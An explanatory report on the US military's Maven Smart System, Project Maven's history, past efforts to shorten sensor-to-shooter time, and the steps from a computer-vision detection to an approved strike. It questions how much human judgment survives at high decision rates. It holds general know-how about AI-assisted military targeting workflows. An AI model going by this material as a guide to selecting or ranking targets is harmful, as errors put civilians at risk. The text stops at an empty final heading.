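# The Maven Smart System, US Army targeting experiments and human judgment

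## The kill chain, Project Maven and the Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System (MSS) is software that the US military uses to find, choose and assign targets. Palantir, an American data-analysis company, builds it. MSS combines feeds from satellites, drones, radars and other sources on one map, which also shows objects that AI models have picked out. It then routes each proposed target through the approvals needed before a unit fires. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, a headquarters whose units deploy at short notice, developed the targeting side of MSS in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Army leaders hope the software will let firing units make 1,000 decisions an hour to choose or dismiss a target. Officials say that a person makes the decision to use force, and Pentagon policy requires that weapon systems allow "appropriate levels of human judgment". The central dispute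 about the system is whether a person can exercise judgment at anything like that rate.

### Targeting terms

Soldiers call artillery, missiles and bombs dropped from aircraft "fires", and "joint fires" when more than one service supplies them. The sequence that leads to their use is the kill chain. Armed forces divide it up in several ways. A convenient version is in Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, a case study of Scarlet Dragon for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It starts once a sensor has turned up something that might be a target, and has six steps:

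1. Identify the object. A long vehicle in a satellite image could be a missile launcher or a fuel truck.
2. Locate it, precisely enough for the weapon that someone may send against it.
3. Filter out everything that is not a lawful and valid target.
4. Prioritise what remains, since there are usually more targets than weapons to hand.
5. Assign each target to a unit that can reach it with a suitable weapon.
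6. Fire.

Analysts then assess the damage, and a target that survived may go through the chain again. The work differs greatly between steps. Locating a target is a matter of measurement, and matching it to a weapon is largely a calculation based on range, time and stocks. The filter step requires judging what the object is, who is near it and what the law of armed conflict permits, and some of the facts needed may not be in any image. A tool that speeds up the whole chain may therefore speed up each step by different means and with different error rates.

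A staff group called a targeting cell does most of this work. It develops targets, checks them and passes them to a commander. A target nomination is a proposal to attack a particular object or person. A deliberate target, such as a command bunker, is one that the staff developed and checked before an operation and that a unit strikes on a schedule. A dynamic target, such as a mobile launcher that leaves its shelter during a battle, turns up or changes too late for the schedule. Speed matters most obviously for dynamic targets, because they move. It also matters for deliberate targets, because a large opening attack needs a long list of them and each entry can go out of date between the check and the strike.

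### How an image-reading project became a targeting system

The Pentagon's original problem was too much video. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, drones sometimes filmed around the clock and nobody reviewed the footage, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Satellite images added to the problem. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's images.

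Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel and intelligence officer, came to the Pentagon in 2016 and joined a group advising Bob Work, then deputy secretary of defense, on how to keep a technological lead over rival powers. According to Probasco, Cukor persuaded Work to concentrate on AI. In April 2017 Work signed a memo creating the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, which Cukor led and which became known as Project Maven. Its first task was to supply models that could detect, tag and track objects in surveillance footage, so that analysts did not have to watch all of it. Cameron Stanley, who later led Project Maven and now heads the Pentagon's AI office, argued for this at a public demonstration in March 2026, saying that people who stare at screens all day "get tired, they get distracted, they miss things" (DefenseScoop, *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition*,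 2026).

Google was an early technology partner but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested against the company's part in military AI. Palantir stepped in shortly afterwards and has been the main industry partner since, though never the only one. Probasco counted at least 21 software and AI companies that helped develop MSS for Scarlet Dragon, including Microsoft, IBM and Amazon's cloud business, and interviewees put the number as high as 70. The contractor ECS Federal added and dropped companies as the soldiers' needs changed.

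Cukor wanted AI to do more than speed up image analysis. Before coming to the Pentagon, he had written about joining intelligence to operations, which act on what intelligence finds. The Army first offered to partner his team with a military intelligence brigade. Cukor found more interest at the XVIII Airborne Corps, from its commander, General Erik Kurilla, and from Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, an artillery officer who became the corps's "AI fires officer". At the time, the Army staffs who coordinate fires had no easy access to satellite data. Kurilla judged the project more by how efficiently the corps could target than by software milestones.

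That choice of measure strongly influenced what MSS became. An analyst's aid can succeed by finding more objects or mislabelling fewer of them, but Kurilla tested how well the corps completed the whole kill chain. The developers were free to change direction as long as the corps got better at this. Kurilla took the idea with him to US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East.

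In 2022, the Biden administration divided most of Project Maven, which had been run from the office of the undersecretary of defense for intelligence and security, between two bodies. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery and makes maps for the military and the intelligence agencies, took the geospatial work, including the production of computer-vision models. The Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) paid for the MSS licences and managed the functions that deal with text. The move was slow, which CDAO's deputy head blamed on a stopgap budget that froze money for new arrangements (Demarest, 2022, *Pentagon’s Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*).

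### Three things called Maven

People now use "Maven" for the programme, the detection models and MSS. The distinction matters when something goes wrong, because different offices are responsible for a model that misidentifies a truck as a launcher and for an officer who approves the truck as a target.

Work's memo began Project Maven. No single body runs the programme now, and observers disagree about whether it still exists. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) refers to the "now-defunct Project Maven", while CSIS use "Maven" for a current Pentagon programme with many lines of effort, including MSS. The disagreement is mostly about labels, because Cukor's team no longer exists but the two bodies that divided its work are continuing it.

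NGA runs the detection models, which take in an image or video and output the type and location of each object they detect. The agency made its portion of the old project, called NGA Maven, a formal acquisition program in its own right on 7 November 2023, according to Defense Daily's *Project Maven Transitions to Program of Record*. In written testimony to a House subcommittee on 25 March 2026, *National Security Space Programs*, NGA deputy director Brett Markham said that NGA Maven produces millions of detections and has more than 30,000 active users. Markham added that military commands had told the agency it cut the time needed to detect an object of interest by as much as 80 percent "in some cases". That is a best-case figure for speed, reported by satisfied users, and the testimony has no figure for how often the detections are right.

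MSS is the software on the user's screen. It displays detections from NGA's models and from other sources, combines them with data on friendly forces, weapons and much else, and supports the steps from a possible target to an order to fire. It partly overlaps with NGA Maven, since Markham's description of NGA Maven also includes tools for analysing and displaying data. The two user counts probably overlap too, so they should not be added together.

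*Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a Marine Corps message that describes MSS as a government-owned, contractor-operated commercial platform holding the Pentagon's own data and interfaces. In the March demonstration, Stanley called it "Palantir's software-as-a-service product". The two descriptions are consistent if the government owns the data and the parts configured for its own use, and rents the underlying platform.

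### The March 2026 memo and who runs MSS now

On 9 March 2026, while MSS was in heavy use in the war against Iran, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg signed a four-page memo on its future. He ordered NGA to hand over the administration, oversight and support of MSS to a program office inside CDAO. According to CSIS, the deadline for that transfer was 30 days. The undersecretary for research and engineering was to replace NGA in authorising the system to run on military networks, and all MSS contracts were to move to an existing Army enterprise agreement.

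Feinberg also ordered officials to make MSS a program of record by 30 September, the end of the fiscal year. A program of record is a formally approved acquisition program with its own line in the defense budget and a place in the Pentagon's five-year spending plan. Feinberg wrote that the status would bring stable funding, "rigorous testing and evaluation standards" and clear accountability. Emelia Probasco, who wrote the Scarlet Dragon study, thought the status would be useful mainly as a signal. In DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), Probasco said that the services don't really take on training and maintenance for a system until it becomes a program of record, which is why MSS had no formal training. Probasco also credited the system's rapid growth to how little structure it had, and worried that the new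 status might stifle innovation.

A former senior defense official raised a different concern in the same article, saying that a command-and-control platform is "fundamentally different" from one that shares information and displays the situation. Until then, MSS had come up with targets and handed them to people for review, but the official said program-of-record status could in theory lead to "doing targeting off of it". The official may have overstated the change, since soldiers at Scarlet Dragon were already sending targets through MSS for approval years earlier, but MSS is moving toward command and control. CJADC2, the "Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control" in the headline, is the Pentagon's plan to connect every sensor, weapon and commander across the services. Feinberg asked for a study of whether a future CJADC2 office should permanently house MSS.

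It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the September deadline. Feinberg had allowed the research and engineering office to adjust any date that would disrupt delivery to the forces. In August a Pentagon official told DefenseScoop that the department was "continuing to evaluate programmatic options", which suggests the matter was not settled. On 24 November Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, still wrote of a directive to mature MSS into a program of record, without reporting that anyone had completed it. There is stronger evidence that oversight moved to CDAO, because Army Colonel Molly Solsbury was its program director for MSS by August.

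CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November 2026, after President Trump ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". According to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), existing programmes continue without interruption and MSS is among those the office supports. Nearly all the documents about MSS predate the change and use the name CDAO. Stanley still leads the office. An anonymous source told Vincent that Solsbury no longer directs the MSS programme, and Pentagon spokespersons would not say who does, even though the system's new status was supposed to establish "clear lines of accountability".

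NGA appears to have kept its models. Feinberg's instructions concern MSS, and Markham still presented NGA Maven to Congress as the agency's own program 16 days after the memo. Katrina Manson, a journalist who has written a book on Project Maven, told DefenseScoop that the memo changed nothing for NGA's part "in theory", but that this would need checking. NGA referred DefenseScoop's questions about the handover to the Pentagon, which declined to answer them, citing operational security.

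### Users and money

MSS reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said at a conference in September 2026 that it had about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by then (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Palantir has said that the number doubles every six months. Growth from May 2025 to January 2026 matched that rate almost exactly. At the same rate, MSS would have had about 127,000 users in September, so growth may have slowed a little, though "more than 100,000" could include a figure that high.

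Most of these people are probably not choosing targets. All the combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in each region or function, use MSS, and by September 2026 it was spreading into logistics, force readiness, supply chains and budgeting, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). The Marine Corps opened MSS to all its commands on 1 October and has replaced its manual situation reports with a Maven application. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some 5,500 Marines used the system in a single month that summer. The user count is good evidence that the military has come to depend on MSS, but it is weak evidence of how many people take part in targeting and doesn't show how many check each target.

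In May 2024 the Army awarded Palantir a five-year, $480 million contract that expanded MSS from a prototype with a limited number of operators to thousands of users at five combatant commands and on the Joint Staff, according to Albon (2024) in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*. A year later the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. The ceiling is the most the government may order under the contract, and actual spending can fall well short of it.

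For fiscal 2027, the Pentagon asked Congress for more than $2 billion for "Mission Command Applications", the budget line that pays for MSS licences, engineering, cloud computing and outside developers. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026) compares that with planned spending of about $103 million in fiscal 2025 and $240 million in 2026. More than $1.5 billion of the request is for wider access to MSS, so the Pentagon wants more for one year of expansion than the existing ceiling allows through 2029. It plans to request over $1.9 billion a year for the same budget line from 2028 to 2031. CSIS's figure for 2027 is higher, at $2.3 billion, because it also covers the Joint Fires Network, a separate battle-management platform.

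## How the US military shortened sensor-to-shooter time before AI

For about 25 years before Project Maven, the US military tried to speed up the kill chain with drones, better communications, shared databases and changes to who could approve a strike. It usually measured speed by sensor-to-shooter time, the time from first detecting a target to passing it to a unit that can fire on it or, in some accounts, to the strike itself. The four main steps are finding the target, reporting it, getting approval to attack and bringing a weapon to the spot, usually by air.

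A published sensor-to-shooter time is hard to interpret without knowing when the measurement started and stopped. *The Iraqi File* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2003) describes a strike during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Staff Sergeant Brandy Hudson, an imagery analyst in Virginia, noticed an anti-aircraft missile system at an Iraqi airfield that was absent from pictures taken five hours earlier. Hudson called the targeting cell in Saudi Arabia, and a fighter destroyed the system less than an hour after Hudson noticed it. The time would be longer if measured from when a camera first recorded the missiles, because the picture had to wait for someone to look at it. Years later, Project Maven's first task was to shorten the wait between recording an image and identifying what it showed.

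### Scud launchers in 1991

In the 1991 Gulf War, air commanders worked from an air tasking order, a daily schedule that matched aircraft to targets. Staffs needed about three days to take each order from first guidance to completed missions. The cycle still took 72 hours in 2003, according to *Command in Air War* (Kometer, 2005), an Air Force officer's doctoral thesis.

Three days was fast enough to strike a bridge, but far too slow to strike the trucks from which Iraq launched its Scud ballistic missiles. *Time-Critical Targeting* (Marzolf, 2004), a study for the Air Force's Air University, reports that a crew could set up, fire and leave in 35 to 45 minutes, and could be gone within five minutes of firing. American satellites could detect a launch as it happened, but according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, it normally took several hours to process the information, get it to combat forces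 and put aircraft in the air. Iraq launched 88 Scuds in 43 days. The coalition dedicated more than 4,700 sorties to hunting them, but Marzolf writes that postwar intelligence found no proof that the sorties had destroyed any.

Faster communication alone would not have solved this. If staffs had cut the lag to one hour, a crew that left after five minutes would still have had a 55-minute start. Aircraft had to be close by already, or someone had to find the launcher before it fired, which is very hard when the launcher is hidden and sends no signals. The hunt also used aircraft that could have attacked the Iraqi army. Lieutenant General Michael Moseley, who ran the air campaign in 2003, concluded that the best defence was to destroy the missiles before their crews could deploy them, according to Air Force Magazine's *Washington Watch*.

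### Kosovo and Afghanistan

In 1999, NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days over its repression in Kosovo. Yugoslav forces dispersed and hid their vehicles, so the air commander, Lieutenant General Michael Short, had a small team set up a "flex targeting" cell during the campaign. One part of the cell looked for air defences. It started from intercepted signals when it had them, then tried to send a Predator drone or a U-2 spy plane to confirm the position. Kometer writes that it had two Predators and one U-2 for all of Kosovo and Serbia. Their images went to a base in England and then by undersea cable to analysts in California, and it sometimes took hours to get an answer back.

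Another part of the cell dealt with troops and vehicles on the ground. Its members could see the positions of NATO aircraft on a shared display, which their predecessors in 1991 could not. But they often had to decide whether a target was valid, and for that they relied on descriptions radioed to them through several relays.

In Kosovo, faster links could not remove the delay in identifying targets. According to Marzolf, the radar on JSTARS aircraft detected moving vehicles but could not distinguish a tank from a tractor pulling refugees, so somebody had to look again with a different sensor. Strike aircraft also often needed escorts to suppress air defences, and some targets escaped when no escorts were available. A RAND study that Marzolf cites concluded that NATO's attempt to systematically destroy the Yugoslav forces was largely unsuccessful. It recommended that the United States and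 its allies get better at locating, identifying and rapidly striking mobile targets.

In the war in Afghanistan, which began in October 2001, the US military found targets and communicated about them much faster. Predators were much more common than before, and their live video now played on the main floor of the air operations centre in Saudi Arabia. Special operations teams on the ground could describe targets by radio. The CIA and the Air Force had also begun to arm Predators with Hellfire missiles, so the aircraft that found a target could attack it without calling in another. This helped only where a Predator was already nearby, because at its cruising speed of 70 to 90 knots it needed more than an hour to fly 100 miles.

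Colonel Jeffrey Hodges ran the operations centre's cell for urgent targets with four other people. They had no written procedures and no training on the equipment, yet within a week they were coordinating almost every attack mission. Strike aircraft now flew to an area and waited there for a target, which removed most of the flying time between finding a target and attacking it.

Approval became the slowest step. US Central Command, in Florida, had to approve most strikes, except those inside pre-agreed zones or directed by a controller on the ground. Kometer found that its approval sometimes took hours. In Saudi Arabia, Hodges's team collected agreement by phone, by chat and by carrying a spreadsheet around for signatures. The military lawyer sat in another part of the building, and the specialists who measured exact coordinates sat in another building. Better communications probably contributed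 to the delay, because the live video also reached Florida, where senior officers could follow individual strikes and keep the decision for themselves.

### The targeting cell of 2003

For the invasion of Iraq, General Tommy Franks, the head of Central Command, drew up a table of who could approve attacks on each category of urgent target. Moseley could approve attacks on many of them, and he let the chief of the targeting cell approve attacks on Scuds from the operations floor. This saved a great deal of time without any new software.

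The cell did get new software, called the Automated Deep Operations Coordination System. It held a shared list of urgent targets, with a box for each organisation that had to agree, and the cell waited for all the boxes to turn green. In a 2004 exercise, Kometer watched a similar cell led by Wing Commander Bryan Trace, a British officer who had been a deputy chief of the 2003 cell. Trace followed ten or eleven chat rooms for signs of a new target, compared each candidate with the commander's guidance and entered it in the list. Two attack coordinators then searched the tasking order for an aircraft that was close enough and had a suitable weapon. Where necessary, others arranged for another sensor to check the target, measured the coordinates or estimated the likely harm to civilians.

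The Air Force's own version of the kill chain is find, fix, track, target, engage, assess, or F2T2EA:

- **Find:** detect something that may be a target.
- **Fix:** establish what it is and exactly where.
- **Track:** keep it in view if it moves.
- **Target:** choose a weapon and get approval.
- **Engage:** attack.
- **Assess:** check the result, and attack again if necessary.

According to *Army Tactical Missile System and Fixed-Wing*, a thesis that compares missiles with aircraft for urgent targets, planners in the "target" phase weigh range, accuracy, the threat from enemy defences and the risk of using the weapon. The phase also includes the decision whether to attack, so a single figure for "targeting" time does not show how long anyone thought about that decision.

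In the U.S. Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), Moseley's staff counted 156 coalition missions in 30 days against "time-sensitive targets", a label that Franks and Moseley reserved for leaders, terrorists and weapons of mass destruction. They counted another 686 against "dynamic targets", which were mobile or otherwise important. Together, these missions made up about 4 percent of the some 20,000 strikes that Air Force Magazine (2003) reported for the war, and averaged 28 a day, or slightly more than one an hour. The number of decisions was higher, because the count leaves out targets that the cell considered and rejected.

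Reported times for the cell depend on what was measured. In *Time-sensitive targeting adds combat flexibility*, an officer in the cell told Orban, who was writing for the air command's own public affairs office, that it had supported special operations teams within two to three minutes. Presumably, the troops in such cases had already identified the enemy and aircraft were close by. StrategyPage's *Leadership* (2003), which gives no source, puts the time to hit an urgent target at 20 minutes in many cases but usually closer to an hour.

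The effect of this speed is difficult to judge. Iraq launched 19 surface-to-surface missiles during the 21-day advance on Baghdad and none at Israel, a great improvement on 1991. But special operations forces were also searching the western desert, and Iraq may have had no Scuds left to fire. Of the 156 time-sensitive missions, 102 were against weapons of mass destruction. American inspectors later concluded that Iraq had no stockpiles of these weapons, though the category probably included missiles and other means of delivery. Another 50 missions were against Iraqi leaders, and a quick attack could work only if the leader was at the place attacked. Human Rights Watch reported in December 2003 that none of those 50 had killed its intended target.

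The cell had only 25 people, according to Orban, while the U.S. Air Force counted 1,966 in the whole operations centre. Probasco's comparison of about 20 soldiers using MSS with a 2003 cell of more than 2,000 appears to be based on the size of the whole centre.

### Raids that found the next target

Special operations forces hunting insurgents in Iraq could reach a house quickly but often did not know which house to go to, so they used a cycle of find, fix, finish, exploit, analyse and disseminate (F3EAD). "Finish" means to capture or kill the target. Unlike F2T2EA, which ends with the attack and a check on whether it worked, F3EAD puts the attack halfway through and uses the remaining steps to identify the next target.

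A raiding team brings back phones, papers, computers and prisoners. Specialists copy the devices and translate the papers while interrogators question the prisoners about what the team found. Analysts look for links, such as a number in one man's phone that leads to another address, and pass them to other teams. If they work fast enough, the next raid can happen the same night, before the prisoners' associates learn of the capture and move.

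General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the special operations task force, has described finding unopened bags of captured material. He brought analysts from several agencies together with the raiding teams and had them share their findings widely. By his account, the task force carried out 18 raids in August 2004 and 300 in August 2006, with only small increases in staff and money.

F3EAD raised throughput more than it cut sensor-to-shooter time, because it mainly saved time between one raid and the next. The number of raids could therefore rise 17-fold without each raid becoming 17 times faster. The task force also acquired more surveillance aircraft in those years, which contributed to the increase. A count of raids does not show how many teams entered the wrong house. Because the cycle uses the results of one raid to choose the next, a wrong link from one raid may also become the reason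 for another.

### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

On 7 May 1999, during the Kosovo campaign, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms-procurement agency. The targeting involved no AI and was not especially rushed, since intelligence officers had begun considering the headquarters in March. CIA director George Tenet explained the error to Congress that July (Tenet (1999), *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*).

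The CIA had the headquarters' street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, but a bomber needs coordinates. In mid-April, an intelligence officer tried to locate the address using three maps, none of which marked the headquarters or showed the embassy's current location. The officer used land-navigation techniques that the military teaches for locating distant objects. These techniques give only an approximate position, and the officer chose a building about 300 metres from the headquarters.

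The error then got through several reviews. The CIA considered the target at three meetings, and nobody asked how the officer had located it. The package carried no warning about the location, so reviewers at US European Command and the Joint Staff assumed it was accurate. They compared the coordinates with a database entry that an analyst had made for the same target, a process Tenet called circular. Staff also searched for embassies, hospitals and other sensitive sites near the coordinates, but every database still listed the Chinese embassy at the address it had left in 1996, about four miles away. Satellite images showed no flags or other markings.

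Some American officials had visited the embassy and knew where it was. A 1997 intelligence report also contained the correct address, but nobody had entered it in the databases. Tenet had warned about the state of the databases in a secret document two months before the bombing, according to Hess (2000) in *Secret CIA Document Spelled Out Intelligence Failures*.

An officer who had nothing to do with the target nearly caught the error after hearing about it and remembering that the headquarters was a block away. On 4 May the officer phoned the task force in Naples to raise this doubt. That evening the officer found information that supported it, but left for a training course without passing it on. Back at work on 7 May, the officer learned that the building was on that night's list and phoned Naples again, but the aircraft was already on its way. The people in Naples say they understood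 the officer to mean that the building was still a legitimate target, even if it was not the headquarters.

Deputy Secretary of Defense John Hamre told the same hearing that senior officers who approve targets ask whether a target is legitimate, what destroying it would achieve and what else the bombs might damage, but do not normally question how an analyst located it. Hamre (1999), *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999*, states that the embassy was the only one of more than 900 targets to be misidentified during target development, and that the system worked for 99.9 percent of them.

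That percentage is probably too generous. The Pentagon had found 30 cases of unintended damage and had not yet established whether human error or mechanical failure caused 14 of them. The embassy was also the only target in the war that the CIA had nominated, as The Independent reported from the hearing, so this way of producing a target failed the only time it was used. Tenet said the agency had never before proposed and assembled a target package entirely on its own.

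### Clerical delays and checks

A delay is at least partly a check if someone might learn something during it that alters or stops the strike; otherwise it is clerical. Many of the delays in these wars were plainly clerical. Images had to travel between Europe and California, and Hodges's team had to walk between offices. In 2003 the Army's and Air Force's targeting systems exchanged only some of their data, so liaison staff typed in the rest by hand. In the 2004 exercise, a single person relayed approvals for the attacking forces. Kometer saw this take several minutes, and once 20 minutes, after everyone had agreed to the attack.

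Other delays did change decisions. *Team reduces civilian casualties with exact targeting* (Stutz, 2003) reports that the 2003 team had to estimate the chance of harm to civilians before each strike and then look for a weapon that would reduce it. A senior intelligence official said in USINFO's *May 10 Background Briefing on China Embassy Bombing* (1999) that reviewers had on "numerous occasions" dropped targets or changed aim points after finding such risks. John Fyfe, an American officer who served in the 2003 operations centre, wrote that British officers there reviewed the risks again before approving strikes, while American leaders pressed ahead. He reported no friendly fire and no significant civilian damage on the British-led shifts, though the tighter rules the British worked under may partly explain this.

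Part of the wait for approval from Florida was for a busy person to become available, and part was for that person to think. Franks and Moseley cut both when they delegated the decision in 2003, and nobody seems to have measured how much of each they cut. Flying time can also leave room for second thoughts, though it is neither clerical work nor a deliberate check. The last warning about the embassy came while the bomber was in the air, and a faster weapon would have removed that chance to reconsider.

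Faster software is easiest to justify when it removes clerical delays, because this doesn't reduce human judgment and may give staff more time to check each target, though they may use that time to approve more targets instead. More or longer checks are not necessarily better. Before the Belgrade embassy bombing, several reviews over several weeks added almost nothing because all the reviewers relied on the same location and the same databases. Hamre suggested that each target folder should describe how the analyst had located the target, with stricter standards for city offices than for oil refineries. This would have added a few lines for senior officers to read, and Hamre believed they would have questioned the embassy's coordinates if they had known the method.

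## From a detection on a screen to an approved target

The officials who approved the Belgrade target mistook a rough estimate of its location for an established fact. MSS leaves room for the same mistake, because a symbol on its map can stand for anything from a model's unchecked output to a target that a commander has approved. Five terms mark the stages:

| Term | What it claims | How it can be wrong |
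|---|---|---|
| Detection | A vehicle is here. | The object is a rock, or the vehicle has left. |
| Identification | It is a military vehicle, such as a rocket launcher. | It is a fuel truck or a decoy. |
| Target nomination | Someone with authority should consider attacking it. | Destroying it would achieve little. |
| Validated target | An attack on it would be lawful and would serve the commander's aims. | Civilians are sheltering next to it. |
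| Approved target | Attack it now, with this weapon. | It has moved, or another target needed the weapon more. |

Each claim needs its own evidence. An image may establish that a truck is beside a warehouse, but it will not show whether people are asleep inside or how many missiles the commander has left. Katrina Manson told The Wire China that Maven's models in Ukraine could not pick out tanks that had lost their turrets. Labelling such a wreck "tank" would be a correct detection, but firing at it would waste a missile.

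The distinction has also mattered politically. In 2022 the XVIII Airborne Corps began using MSS to send Ukraine "points of interest", which often included a time, an elevation and a slightly imprecise location, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book. The Americans avoided the word "target" so as not to imply that they were fighting Russia themselves. Officially, they reported only that something was there, and the Ukrainians decided whether to attack it. In practice the report and the decision were sometimes seconds apart, as Manson says in *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), which left hardly any time for a separate check.

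### Data feeds and the first box

Suppose a long truck carrying a rocket launcher has parked beside a warehouse on the edge of a town. A satellite has just photographed the area, and a drone is filming a nearby road.

MSS first has to bring such sources together. US Central Command's version drew on 179 of them in 2024, according to CSIS, and industry sources say the number has grown a lot since. Many use formats designed for separate systems, so the software has to convert their data before putting it on the map. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's first chief, has said that before such tools, analysts spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. That is surely a rough estimate, but it explains why users value the map even where they distrust the AI.

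A computer-vision model then scans the satellite image. Such models normally output a rectangle, a label such as "launcher" and a score for how well the pixels fit the label. The software displays the rectangle if the score is above a threshold. People chose which feeds to connect, which models to run and where to set the threshold, but nobody has yet looked at this truck. The user sees a yellow box in the image. Friendly forces and no-strike zones, such as schools and hospitals, have blue outlines, according to *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*.

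How the software marks an object affects what a person can check. The first models Project Maven sent to Somalia, in 2017, assessed each video frame separately, so boxes flickered on and off as a model found an object in one frame and missed it in the next. Analysts found this distracting and soon stopped using the models. The team also had to choose between drawing a box around a person and covering them with a coloured blob, which might hide a weapon on their shoulder, as Manson recounts in Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*.

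### Confirmation and nomination

An analyst now has to confirm that the box contains a launcher. They can zoom in, open older images of the place, look for a radar return or an intercepted signal, or ask for the drone to fly over. They can also accept the label without checking further. In a 2020 test at an Army base in North Carolina, a program picked out a decommissioned tank in satellite images and prompted soldiers to confirm it. After they did, the system sent a message to a HIMARS, a truck that fires guided rockets (OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) reproduces this account).

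Confirmation can be very quick. Manson describes an Army artillery targeter who distrusted the system at first but later found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets came up, with little sense of why the software had flagged them (GZERO Media (2026)). This is one soldier's experience, and it doesn't show how many of those acceptances were wrong. But it means that an analyst's confirmation can be anything from a comparison of several sensors to a glance at a box on the screen.

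The next step is nomination. Cameron Stanley demonstrated it at Palantir's conference in March 2026, and Flecto's *Multi-Domain AI* has a transcript with captioned images of the screen. A user right-clicks on a vehicle in drone video and chooses "Nominate to board" from a menu. Stanley described this as "left click, right click, left click". The vehicle then appears as a card on a target board, and users move the card through columns that represent stages of the work.

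Stanley still called the vehicle a "detection" after this step, and the target was still named "Computer Vision Detection" on the screen when the software matched a weapon to it. Someone who joined at that point could not have told from the name whether anyone had confirmed the detection. A ten-minute talk need not follow every procedure, and a real unit would presumably rename the target.

Much of the time MSS saves here was spent on clerical work. Staff used to move the same information by hand between eight or nine systems. Stanley said that in the early Scarlet Dragon exercises, the models' detections ended up in an operations centre full of whiteboards, static pictures and PowerPoint slides. Two months after that remark, Stanley told Congress that the best computer-vision models "mean nothing inside a broken workflow" (Stanley (2026), *Written Statement for the Record*).

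Palantir's *Target Workbench* (2023), a brochure for target-management software with a very similar board, describes what a card can contain. Users attach images, documents and detections, and set the location. The software logs every change and can warn that intelligence is getting old. It also helps users prioritize targets using the commander's high-payoff target list, which names the kinds of target whose loss would most help the commander's plan.

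The board can hide columns that a user has no permission to see. In Palantir's example, an imagery analyst sees only "In Investigation" and "Sent for Approval". Hiding columns protects secrets, but an analyst who thought the image was poor may never learn that the target has gone forward, so the analyst has to write that doubt on the card. The brochure also lists no field for how a target was located, although an analyst could put this in a note. John Hamre wanted that information in every folder after Belgrade.

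### No-strike lists and legal advice

A no-strike list records places that forces must not attack, such as schools and hospitals. The software can compare the launcher's coordinates with the list. If a listed clinic stands 60 metres away, the user sees its outline on the map. If nobody has added the clinic to the list, no outline appears, so an area that someone has checked and found clear looks the same as one that nobody has checked. The Chinese embassy in Belgrade escaped notice in this way.

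People have to do most of the remaining work. The law of armed conflict permits attacks only on military objectives. It forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, and requires attackers to take feasible precautions. A rocket launcher is clearly a military objective, so the lawyer would probably ask about the warehouse, such as whether anyone is inside and whether the unit could wait until the truck drives off. Labels from a computer-vision model don't provide this information.

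In Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM*, Shashank Joshi of The Economist describes the usual sequence for planned strikes. Intelligence staff build a database of possible targets along with the no-strike lists. A specialist called a weaponeer matches targets with available munitions, and a lawyer then tells the commander what the consequences of various strikes would be. Other staff turn the result into a war plan and orders. The weaponeer probably comes before the lawyer because the expected harm depends on the weapon. A large bomb aimed at a truck might also bring down a nearby warehouse, while a small missile might destroy only the truck. Staff therefore can't finish validating a target until someone has proposed a way to attack it.

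In Stanley's demonstration, the columns on the board were "deliberate", "dynamic", "pending pairing", "paired", "in execution", "pending BDA" (battle damage assessment) and "complete". None was for validation or legal review. Units can add their own columns and required approvals, so this is not evidence that they skip the checks. But the demonstration is the best public view of MSS, and it doesn't show where those checks happen, what the lawyer has on screen or how long the lawyer takes.

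### Ranking the weapons

MSS next proposes how to attack the launcher by ranking the aircraft, vehicles and artillery that could reach it. In the demonstration, users could adjust five criteria with sliders: "AGM match", time to target, distance, fuel and munitions. AGM probably stands for attack guidance matrix, a table in which a commander specifies how to attack each kind of target.

A weighted sum is a simple way to produce such a ranking, but the result can depend heavily on the weights. In an invented example, an armed drone near the warehouse scores 0.9 for time and 0.2 for fuel, while a rocket battery farther back scores 0.5 for time and 1.0 for fuel. If time has a weight of 0.8 and fuel 0.2, the drone ranks first, with 0.76 to the battery's 0.60. If both have a weight of 0.5, the battery ranks higher, with 0.75 to the drone's 0.55. Whoever sets the sliders therefore makes part of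 the decision, perhaps hours before the launcher appears.

The user sees ranked options and can accept the "top match" or choose another. In the demonstration, the top match was STRYKER1, which had a heavy machine gun and 750 rounds and could reach the target in 4 minutes and 23 seconds. None of the five criteria measures expected harm to civilians. The top match is therefore the most convenient option within the commander's guidance, and the weaponeer and lawyer still have to consider whether it is acceptable.

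### Approval, order and damage assessment

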